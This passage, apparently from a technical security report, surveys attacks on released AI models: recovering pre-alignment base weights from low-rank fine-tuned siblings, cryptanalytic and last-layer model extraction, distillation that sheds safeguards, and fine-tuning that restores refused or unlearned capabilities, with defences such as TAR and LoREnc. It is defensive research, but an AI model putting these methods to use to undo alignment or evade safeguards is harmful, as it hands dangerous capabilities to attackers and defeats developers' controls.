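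3. Keep the updates fixed, subtract each from its sibling, and set Ŵ to the average of the results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Ŵ stops changing.

Suppose the hidden base is the 3×3 matrix diag(2,2,2), and the developer releases diag(3,2,2), diag(2,3,2) and diag(2,2,3). Each update adds 1 to one diagonal entry, so it has rank 1.

The average of the three releases has 7/3 in each diagonal entry, which is too high by 1/3. Subtracting this average from the first release leaves diag(2/3, −1/3, −1/3). Keeping only the largest entry gives an estimated update of diag(2/3, 0, 0), and subtracting that from the release gives diag(7/3, 2, 2). Two of the diagonal entries are now correct. The other releases give diag(2, 7/3, 2) and diag(2, 2, 7/3), and the average of these three results has 19/9 in each diagonal entry.

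| Round | Diagonal entries of Ŵ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 7/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 19/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 55/27 | 1/27 |

In each round, only one of the three matrices still has the error in any given entry, so averaging them cuts the error to a third. After 16 rounds, the error is below 10⁻⁸.

If the developer had released only the first two matrices, the attacker could not have known which base was right. Both diag(2,2,2), with updates that each add 1, and diag(3,3,2), with updates that each subtract 1, fit exactly. The third release rules out diag(3,3,2) because the two differ in all three diagonal entries, which would take an update of rank 3.

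Block, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models*. They wanted to train a base that adapts well to new tasks, but their objective has the same form as the attacker's. For linear models with symmetric updates that point in independent directions, three siblings are enough to make the true base the only exact solution, whatever the rank of the updates, while two can leave infinitely many solutions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find the true base. Even with three or more siblings, Block and colleagues could choose updates that trap a step-by-step search in a wrong answer, though this almost never happened with random updates.

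### Finding the rank

The basic algorithm can converge slowly and inaccurately when the rank is high. Horwitz and colleagues therefore added a rank scheduler, which allows only rank-1 updates at first so that the algorithm finds the largest part of each change before the details. The scheduler doubles the allowed rank whenever progress stalls, and jumps to the full rank halfway through the run if it isn't already there. In an experiment on the image generator Stable Diffusion, 98% of the matrices reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁶ or better with the scheduler, compared with 40% without it.

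The scheduler needs the final rank, which the developer may not have announced. The attacker can estimate it by subtracting one sibling from another. This cancels the base and leaves Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most rᵢ + rⱼ. Every pair of siblings gives one such inequality, and the attacker takes the smallest ranks that satisfy them all. In the example, the first two releases differ by diag(1, −1, 0), which has rank 2, and the three pairs give a rank of 1 for each update. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on hundreds of combinations of real updates and got every rank right.

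Subtraction reveals which matrices the developer fine-tuned, since the others are identical in all siblings. It also exposes models that don't belong in the set. When the researchers added a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set of descendants of version 1.5, its difference from each of the others had full rank.

An attacker doesn't know the true base, so they cannot measure the error directly, but they can measure how well the current guess fits the siblings. In a Stable Diffusion run, the logarithms of the misfit and of the true error had a correlation of 0.994. A good fit indicates a small error only if there are enough siblings. With the two matrices above, a wrong base also fits perfectly.

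The procedure takes about eight lines of Python, excluding the scheduler. It handles each matrix separately, so it can run on many cheap machines at once. A cluster of desktop graphics cards recovered the original weights of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, in under five minutes.

### LoWRA Bench and the results

Horwitz and colleagues published their test set, LoWRA Bench, which has 544 base matrices from three models and more than 8,000 fine-tuned versions of them. The data files store the true base matrix and the separate update factors for every layer, so other researchers can merge the updates, run an attack and score it.

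The first target is ViT, an image classifier, which the researchers fine-tuned on 15 datasets. For the second, Stable Diffusion 1.5, they downloaded 15 updates that other people had posted on Civitai, an online marketplace. For the third, Mistral-7B, they trained 15 fine-tuned versions, first with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then with preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers that raters preferred.

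The table compares Spectral DeTuning with two simple guesses at the base: a single fine-tuned sibling and the average of all the siblings used. The values are averages over ten random choices of siblings, and lower is better throughout.

| Target and number of siblings | Measure | One sibling | Average of siblings | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 5 | Weight error | −4.602 | −5.214 | −15.942 |
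| | Difference in activations | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.000001 |
| Stable Diffusion, 5 | Weight error | −6.921 | −7.540 | −17.816 |
| | Difference in images | 0.514 | 0.482 | 0.009 |
| Mistral, supervised tuning, 12 | Weight error | −8.677 | −9.299 | −16.502 |
| | Difference in text (log) | −0.994 | −1.007 | −9.324 |
| Mistral, preference tuning, 8 | Weight error | −9.903 | −10.757 | −22.062 |
| | Difference in text (log) | −3.058 | −3.455 | −14.708 |

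The weight error is the base-10 logarithm of each matrix's mean squared error, averaged over the matrices. A score of −16 means a typical squared error of 10⁻¹⁶, or entries that are off by about 10⁻⁸. On Mistral after supervised tuning, the attack's score is 7.2 lower than the score for the average of the siblings, so its typical entry has an error about 4,000 times smaller.

The choice of scale makes a large difference. In one Stable Diffusion run, the attack scored −17.6 and the average of the siblings scored −7.4, a ten-billion-fold gap in typical squared error. But the ordinary mean squared errors were 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, only 45 times apart, because a few matrices that the attack failed to recover made up most of the attack's total error. Under the formal definition of exact-weight recovery, the result is good but much less impressive. The failures seem to have done little harm,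 since the recovered model's images in that run were almost the same as the original's.

The number of siblings the attack needs varies by model. Mistral after preference tuning had the lowest weight errors of all, but its text did not match the base model's until the researchers used eight siblings. After supervised tuning, the text score still varied widely between runs with twelve siblings, with a mean of −9.3 and a standard deviation of 6.9.

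The siblings' updates can have different ranks. With six Stable Diffusion updates of ranks from 8 to 100, the weight error rose only to −14.5. The image difference was 0.073, compared with 0.307 for the average of the siblings.

### What the experiments leave open

The Mistral result matters most for aligned language models, but it was a laboratory demonstration on a model whose base was already public. The researchers made the fine-tuned versions themselves, by training on random 80% samples of the same data. They wrote in 2024 that they knew of no developer who had released several versions of a foundation model aligned by low-rank adaptation. The Stable Diffusion test is more realistic because people outside the research team made the fine-tuned versions, but they did so to draw things like pastries and small dragons rather than to make the model safer.

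The language test also measured only similarity. The researchers gave the recovered model and the true base 100 prompts from a general instruction-following benchmark and compared the meaning of their answers, which were at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They did not test whether the recovered model would help with anything dangerous. A model with weights this close to the base's should behave like the base, but a separate test would be needed to measure how dangerous Mistral's base is.

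In the table, each preference-tuned model's squared distance from the base is about 17 times smaller than the supervised model's. This is hard to explain, because the paper describes each preference-tuned model as continuing from a supervised one, so it should be at least as far from the base. If the distances for the preference-tuned models count only the change made during preference tuning, the attack undid that change but not the supervised tuning before it.

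Horwitz and colleagues did not attack full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change freely, and called it probably the hardest case. No later paper appears to have attacked it either. The closest follow-up on a language model with a hidden base tried to recover the base's behavior rather than its exact weights. VentureBeat (2025) reported in August that Jack Morris, a researcher at Cornell Tech and Meta, had turned OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model. Morris had only one aligned model to work with, so he trained a small low-rank update on about 20,000 ordinary web documents until the model went back to plain text prediction. This took four days on eight high-end processors. The resulting model would write instructions that the released model refuses to give. Morris said explicitly that he had recovered the base's output distribution "with some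 error" and not its weights, so his result doesn't count as exact-weight recovery.

### Fewer siblings, or siblings that share their safety training

Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence in 2024, but hoped someone would find a training method that would require an attacker to collect an impractical number of models fine-tuned from the same original.

The obvious precaution is to release fewer fine-tuned siblings, but this doesn't make release safe. The two-matrix example and the theorem of Block and colleagues both support the precaution, since two siblings can leave the base undetermined. In the same linear setting, however, every exact solution differs from the true base by a matrix of rank at most 2r, so even a wrong solution is close in that sense. An attacker may also know something else about the base that identifies it among these solutions.

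A developer could also carry out the safety training once, before making the variants, because Spectral DeTuning recovers what the siblings have in common. Suppose the developer of the toy model first turned 2 times the identity into 4 times the identity, as safety training, and then released diag(5,4,4), diag(4,5,4) and diag(4,4,5). The attack would return 4 times the identity, which is the aligned model. It could not recover the original base, because the equations provide no way to separate the base from a change that every sibling shares. Nobody seems to have tested this defence, but it follows directly from the attack's objective and requires almost no extra work. It would also protect against attacks that use siblings outsiders make by fine-tuning the aligned model, since those share the aligned weights too.

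The Mistral siblings were vulnerable because each had separate alignment training. Similar training data alone did not protect them, since the attack recovered the base weights with high precision even though any two of the 80% samples overlapped heavily.

### Higher ranks and full fine-tuning

Raising the rank of the updates makes the attack harder in practice. Horwitz and colleagues varied the rank on ViT and reported two sets of results, both labelled as using five siblings. The weight errors were −15.6 and −15.8 at rank 8, but −4.8 and −9.6 at rank 32, and −4.8 is no better than averaging the siblings. ViT's matrices have 768 rows and columns, though, which is enough for five rank-32 updates to point in independent directions. If Block and colleagues' theorem is a fair guide, the siblings still determined the base weights, and the algorithm failed to find them. A better algorithm, or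 the same one with more siblings, might succeed.

Full-rank updates would violate the attack's central assumption. If each Mᵢ can be any matrix, every candidate base fits the siblings perfectly. However, full fine-tuning can leave other traces of the base. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs and is a common last stage of alignment, changed only 5% to 30% of the weights across ten models and left the rest effectively unchanged. The updates were nearly full-rank, so Spectral DeTuning should fail on them.

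An attacker with several such siblings could compare them entry by entry and keep any value that appears at least twice. If each of five siblings left a random 80% of the entries unchanged, 99.3% of the entries would still have their original value in at least two siblings. The attack would work less well on real siblings, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that separate training runs tend to change the same weights, which are the ones the attacker most needs. Nobody appears to have tried this attack. It would also recover only the weights from just before reinforcement learning, when the model has often already had supervised fine-tuning.

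Supervised fine-tuning is much harder to undo in this way. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning leaves only about 5% to 15% of weights unchanged. If 10% are unchanged, the same calculation gives at least two original values in just 8% of entries. Full supervised fine-tuning therefore looks like the better protection, but this judgment relies on the lack of a known attack, without proof that none exists.

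### Rounding, rescaling and withholding part of the model

Developers often round weights to fewer digits to make a model smaller, which destroys information. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), which covers fine-tuning models that store each weight in 4 bits, notes that merging an update and then rounding again maps many possible originals to the same stored value, so nobody can compute the base from the merged file. The paper treats this as a drawback because developers may want to undo a merge, but it might help a developer who wants to keep the base secret. It may be less of an obstacle to an attacker who has several siblings fine-tuned from the same base. Rounding again changed only 7.4% of the bytes that hold the weights' codes, and the attacker could recover the original values of many of those by comparing siblings. The paper did not test any attack.

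Rescaling the weights is another possible defence. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) includes tests of PaRaMS, an earlier method meant to stop people combining models. PaRaMS multiplies parts of a model's attention matrices by random factors that cancel out when the model runs. If every sibling had its own random factors, the differences between siblings would no longer be low-rank, and Spectral DeTuning would fail as it stands. But the siblings would still be nearly the same apart from these factors, so an attacker could estimate the factors by comparing matching rows, convert all the siblings to the same scale and then run the attack. The attacker would recover a base model that works exactly like the original but has differently scaled weights. In terms of the cipher grades, this is a global deduction without a total break. No published work appears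 to have tested either the defence or this workaround for weight recovery.

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence directly against Spectral DeTuning. The method is for models that run on phones and similar devices, with the base and its adapters stored as separate files. It removes the few strongest components from each base matrix and adds them to the adapters. It then splits each adapter, storing the strongest part in secure hardware as a key and leaving the rest in ordinary memory. When an authorised user runs the model, the pieces add up to the original fine-tuned weights, with less than 1% extra computation.

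On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Spectral DeTuning's error stayed high however many adapters the attacker collected. Two simpler schemes, one with random keys and one with keys taken from the adapters alone, failed to protect the base. The defense probably worked because the attack again found what the siblings share. All the exposed files lack nearly the same strong components, so the attack cannot restore them.

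Ahn and colleagues claim only practical resistance, and they exclude attackers who extract the keys. An attacker with the keys for several adapters could add the pieces together to get the merged siblings that Spectral DeTuning requires. The defence also doesn't work for a model that people can download and run on any computer, because there is nowhere to keep the key.

The protection also does not stop an attacker who only needs a working model. The researchers retrained the protected Stable Diffusion on 100,000 images and measured how well its pictures matched their captions. The original model scored 0.267 and the protected one 0.118. A single pass through the images raised the protected model's score to 0.231, recovering about three-quarters of the loss.

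## Copying a model's function without its weights

An attacker who can only query a model cannot see the matrices that Spectral DeTuning needs, but can still try to build a copy that gives the same answers. Machine learning researchers call this model extraction or model stealing, and grade it by how closely the copy matches the original. Knudsen would classify the equivalent attack on a cipher as a global deduction.

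### Four extraction goals

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines four goals for an attacker who queries a model O to produce a copy Ô. The definitions are for classifiers, which assign a probability to each possible label. In the formulas, argmax picks the most probable label.

| Goal | Condition | What the attacker ends up with |
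|---|---|---|
| Exact extraction | Ô and O have the same architecture and the same weights θ | The original model |
| Functionally equivalent extraction | Ô(x) = O(x) for every input x | A model with the same outputs everywhere |
| Fidelity extraction | Maximise Pr[S(Ô(x), O(x))] for x drawn from D_F | A model that usually agrees with the original on a chosen distribution of inputs, D_F. S is 1 if two outputs count as the same and 0 otherwise |
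| Task accuracy extraction | Maximise Pr[argmax Ô(x) = y] for (x, y) drawn from D_A | A model that is usually right about the task, where y is the true answer |

Accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original model makes mistakes. If it labels a wolf as a dog, a high-fidelity copy should repeat the error, while a high-accuracy copy should label the wolf correctly. Someone stealing a model to use it will want accuracy, but someone who wants to rehearse attacks on the copy needs fidelity, because more of those attacks will then work on the original.

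If exact extraction of an aligned model were possible, it would give the attacker W′ rather than W, so it is a different goal from exact-weight recovery.

In the worst case, even functional equivalence is infeasible to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, which an attacker has to find by trial. With 8-bit inputs, a network only twelve units wide can require about 256⁴ queries, or four billion. They also prove that checking whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, so a challenger in a security game could not always tell whether the attacker had won.

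### Why outputs do not determine the weights

Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction a strawman, because for many networks no number of queries can achieve it. A network with one input and two units is enough to show this. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero.

Network A: y = 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 4·ReLU(−x + 3)

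Now multiply the numbers inside the first unit by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. Halve the numbers inside the second unit and double its outgoing weight. Then swap the two units.

Network B: y = 8·ReLU(−0.5x + 1.5) + 0.3·ReLU(20x − 20)

| x | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 + 0 = 12 |
| 2 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| 4 | 18 + 0 = 18 | 0 + 18 = 18 |

The outputs agree at every other x because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. But the incoming weights are (2, −1) in A and (−0.5, 20) in B, a distance of about 21. An attacker who submitted B in a game to recover A's weights would lose by a wide margin, even though B computes exactly the same function as A.

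Every unit can be rescaled by any positive factor, so infinitely many networks produce the same outputs as A. Queries can at best narrow the possibilities to this family. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines the attacker's goal as finding any network with the same outputs.

### Extraction as cryptanalysis

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) argued that model extraction is a cryptanalytic problem "in disguise", with the weights as the key and queries to the model as a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, so the researchers thought it would be very surprising if neural networks, which are designed to be accurate, also withstood them.

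They measured success with a looser form of functional equivalence. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S

Here ε limits the difference in outputs, not weights, and δ is the share of inputs on which the difference may be larger. Networks A and B are (0, 0)-functionally equivalent. For an aligned model, even a small δ could matter a lot, because forbidden requests may make up a tiny share of S. A copy could then meet the definition and still behave differently on all of them.

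The attack works because a ReLU network's graph consists of straight pieces. Network A has a slope of −4 up to x = 1, then 2 up to x = 3, then 6. Each bend is a point where one unit switches on or off, and the attacker can find it by querying nearby inputs.

The slope changes by 6 at the first bend, the product of the first unit's weights, 2 and 3. At the second bend it changes by 4, the product of 1 and 4, ignoring the sign. The attacker sees only the products, so weights of 20 and 0.3 would explain the first bend equally well. The attacker must also work out which side of its bend each unit is active on. In this example, only one combination of sides gives a slope of −4 on the far left.

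When a network has many inputs, an attacker can find the ratios between a unit's incoming weights by measuring the bend in different directions. Once they have the whole first layer, they can account for its effect and repeat the procedure on the next.

The largest network that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted had about 100,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits. Extracting it took 2²¹·⁵ queries (about three million) and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵. A deeper network with 4,020 weights took about 370,000 queries, with a worst-case error of 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴. Carlini and his colleagues described such results as "total breaks", but in Knudsen's grading they are global deductions, because the attacker recovers the weights only up to reordering and rescaling.

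These networks were tiny compared with a language model. The attack also assumed that the attacker knew the architecture, could choose any input and could see the full numerical outputs, computed to 64-bit precision. Later work has removed some of these assumptions.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that no longer requires knowing the number of layers or their widths. The attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and runs part of the attack for each guess. If the guess is three units too high, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. The full attack succeeded on a wide range of ReLU networks, so keeping the architecture secret does little to protect such networks.

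*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the model's chosen label, not its scores. It counts a copy as functionally equivalent if its labels match the original's on at least a 1 − ε share of inputs from a stated distribution. Jagielski and colleagues would call this fidelity, so claims of "functional equivalence" in this literature vary in strength.

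Language models are harder targets because their transformer blocks combine ReLU-like layers with attention, which lets each word draw on others in the text. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) recovers attention weights in a setting it describes as somewhat simplified. By November 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) had extracted a complete block, though one without positional encoding, which usually tells a transformer the order of the words. A production model stacks many blocks, and nobody appears to have published an attack of this kind that extracts an entire production model.

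### One layer of a production model

However, attackers have extracted part of a commercial language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that starts from the model's output layer. This layer multiplies a hidden vector of h numbers by a matrix E to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and counts these directions. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count stops rising at 2,048, the true value of h.

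The same calculation gives the attacker E·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix with more than a million entries for a model of width 1,024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues proved that queries cannot reveal E exactly in a standard transformer because, as with networks A and B, an opposite change elsewhere in the model can cancel G. They also showed how to narrow G down to rotations and reflections, using the fact that the model scales its hidden vectors to a fixed length. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) builds on this to detect a narrow layer just beneath the last one.

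OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but users could raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used this to work out the scores of the rest of the vocabulary, four tokens at a time. With OpenAI's permission, they extracted the last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in total. They estimated that extracting the same layer from one version of GPT-3.5 would cost up to $2,000, but they recovered only that model's width. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

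The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the next one. They showed that queries alone cannot determine the exact weights, but noted that an attacker who also knows how the developer stores them might be able to recover them. If the weights are stored in 4 or 8 bits, only one of the infinitely many matrices E·G should contain only values that the format allows. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, but particular cases may be easier.

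### Distillation

Most people who copy language models don't try to solve for the weights. In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when someone does it to another developer's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In a joint advisory (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and said they had also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok.

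Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, about as many queries as Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov needed in total to extract their network of 100,000 weights. An exchange with Claude returns far more than a single number, but even 151 million exchanges would be very unlikely to determine the weights of a large language model. According to Anthropic, the distillers wanted skills such as coding, tool use and reasoning. Copying these skills is accuracy extraction, the easiest of the four goals, and doesn't require recovering the weights.

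### What a copy of an aligned model contains

Every query to an aligned model runs the aligned weights, W′. If a developer had reached the same W′ from a different base model, every answer would be the same, so an attacker cannot identify the base model from queries alone. A functionally equivalent copy would refuse the same requests as the aligned model, and the same jailbreak prompts would work on it. The outputs those prompts can elicit are therefore part of the function, but an attacker who samples only ordinary requests will not see them.

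In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether copying a model's outputs also copies abilities that the outputs don't show. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another, the teacher, on English only. They then trained two students to match the teacher's outputs on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

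Once both students matched the teacher almost perfectly, the researchers retrained them on Korean for 500 steps. The student that started from the bilingual model picked up Korean quickly, while the other was about as slow as the teacher, which had never learned it. The hidden ability was in the starting weights, and the outputs didn't reveal it or pass it on. The researchers got a similar result with a teacher closer to what a developer would release, a bilingual model whose Korean they had suppressed by further training.

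This is good evidence that copying an aligned model's outputs does not recover its base model, although the models had only 100 million weights and the experiment suppressed an ability instead of training the model to refuse. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous task will usually still answer questions about the science behind it, and a student model can learn from those answers.

### When the copy loses the safeguards

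Distillation can still leave the attacker with a model that lacks the original's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as a separate filter that screens requests or bans on suspicious accounts, are outside the model, so a student model trained on its answers doesn't have them. Refusals are part of the original model's behaviour, but the student's training data will contain none if the attacker asks only harmless questions.

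In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), researchers trained a version of LLaMA-3 8B on the answers of Meditron-7B, a medical model, then gave the models 50 harmful medical prompts. The student produced unsafe answers to 43, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for LLaMA before the training. Because the teacher was itself often unsafe, the comparison with the original LLaMA is more informative. The student lost many of the refusals it already had, as well as failing to pick up the teacher's. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of loss across several model families after distillation on harmless tasks.

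Including the teacher's safe answers in the training data does not necessarily make the student safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students to resist jailbreaks using a safer model's responses, but the students became less safe. The paper suggests that they imitated surface features of the answers without learning what makes a prompt harmful. *DART* (2026) distilled reasoning about when to treat demographic groups differently, and likewise found that the student learned to reason but did not learn the unstated limits that kept the teacher's answers safe.

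Anthropic's September report says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to models that others distil from it. That is probably right for Claude's filters, but too strong as a general rule about dispositions. *Imprinting* (2026) compared students of two versions of Qwen3-32B, one of which had a disposition to accept harm. The students of that version were more willing to choose harmful tools, and the difference survived filtering and rewriting of the training responses, as well as one common form of safety training. If a teacher's acceptance of harm can pass to a student, some of its caution might too, and an attacker can't be sure in advance which traits the student will pick up.

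An attacker who wants a dangerous model can choose an open model that never refuses as the student, so the attack does not depend on the teacher's refusals failing to transfer. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) that training open models on a safeguarded model's harmless answers recovered about 40% of the gap in harmful capability between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model. In the games defined earlier, training such a student could count as capability restoration if the student scored high enough, even though the attacker never saw the aligned model's weights or got that model to break a rule.

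## Restoring a capability by further training

How much training an attacker needs to restore a capability depends on why the aligned model doesn't already do the forbidden task. The model may be able to do it but refuse, or it may lack the knowledge because the developer tried to erase it or kept it out of the training data. The attacker has to supply different things in each case, though papers on tamper resistance often treat the two as one problem.

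### Refused, erased or never learned

If the model refuses, the attacker only has to train it on examples of a model complying with requests. A few dozen can be enough, and they need not be harmful, since training on ordinary text also weakens refusals. Some attackers can skip this training because people have already published thousands of text models retrained to switch off their safeguards (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

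Developers can remove the knowledge by unlearning or data filtering. Unlearning is further training that lowers a model's performance on a chosen subject, such as dangerous biology, while trying to preserve its other abilities. Data filtering, used in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removes texts on the subject before pretraining so that the model never learns it. If the knowledge really is missing, the attacker must supply texts that teach it. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. They also report that a model trained on filtered data could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, so an attacker with the right documents may not need to retrain the model.

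Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, suggest checking for this by training the model on unrelated data, which cannot restore knowledge the model has lost. They tried this on RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. Training on just 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's ability to answer harmful questions, although RepNoise's developers had said it removed harmful information. An attacker needs no more to recover the capability from a model like this than from one that merely refuses.

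### TamperBench

In TamperBench, the broadest test of refusals, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

Six of the suite's nine attacks train the model on harmful examples: full fine-tuning, low-rank fine-tuning, fine-tuning in French, and three kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which teaches the model to comply when a request comes with a particular framing. Two train only on harmless book text, to imitate a developer who damages the safeguards by accident. The last attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the internal representation of the prompt while the model runs.

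A fine-tuning attack can fail just because the attacker chose poor settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automated search of 40 trials for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, varying the learning rate over a thousandfold range and the number of training steps from 16 to 1,024. They did not search settings for the representation attack, because each run took seven or eight times as much compute.

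From each set of 40 trials, the researchers kept the most harmful result that met the 10% utility bound on MMLU-Pro. That test has ten-option questions in 14 subjects, and they used a sample of 560. The bound is relative, so a model that starts at 45% may fall to 40.5%.

Their harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with another language model as the grader. The averages in the paper fit the following formula, with specificity and convincingness each rated from 1 to 5:

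score = (1 − refusal rate) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

After the malicious attacks, for example, Qwen3-4B still refused 15% of requests, and its responses averaged 4.60 for specificity and 4.51 for convincingness. The formula gives 0.76, the score that Hossain and colleagues report. A score of 0 means no usable harmful content, and 1 means full and detailed compliance.

Because the score includes answer quality, a weak model can look safer than it is. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model gave worse answers.

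### What the search found

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, these scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. These are the worst cases the search found, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

The attacker's choice of method made little difference. The six kinds of harmful training averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models, and one form of jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. The representation attack had a much weaker effect on the larger models. Training on harmless book text left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average of 0.35, well below full compliance but still a poor result for a developer with no harmful intent.

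In a smaller trial, larger models were no more resistant to fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples took Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama under the same kind of attack.

TamperBench also includes base models, so it can show whether any safety training survives an attack. None seems to survive in Llama-3-8B, whose base and instruction-tuned versions both refused 10% of requests after malicious attacks. The instruction-tuned version also gave slightly higher-quality harmful answers. The post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended up a little less harmful than their bases because they refused more requests and gave lower-quality harmful answers.

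A high final score does not always mean that the attack restored much. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before the attack. With a threshold of 0.6, the model would fail the restoration game's requirement that the aligned model start below the target.

### Training against simulated attacks

Researchers had already tried to build models that resist retraining. The best-known attempt is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced in 2024. TAR starts from a model that has already gone through unlearning, then rehearses the attack:

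1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make it less certain about text on that subject.
3. Apply that change to the original weights, together with a second change that keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text as it was.
4. Repeat, for 750 rounds in the main experiments.

The aim in step 2 was crucial. When the researchers tried to make the attacked copy as wrong as possible, its errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack but then fell back, so an attacker could succeed just by continuing. Making the copy as uncertain as possible blocked the simulated attack throughout.

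They tested TAR mainly on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions test expert knowledge close to the hazardous material, on the theory that a model without the former won't have the latter. Guessing scores 25%. These are the biosecurity results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Safeguard | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average of 26 attacks | General knowledge before attack |
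|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU, an earlier unlearning method | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| LLMU, another | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

TAR resisted tampering far better than the earlier methods, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 13 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR version and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model.

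### Why TAR was weaker than reported

The final version of the TAR paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning. An earlier version claimed up to 5,000, which is the claim Qi and colleagues examined. They reran three of the original biosecurity attacks on the released model five times each, using the original code and settings but different random seeds. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered about 45% accuracy. In the new runs, the best of five attempts at each 1,000-step attack exceeded 60%.

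The original results were within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything. But an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best model.

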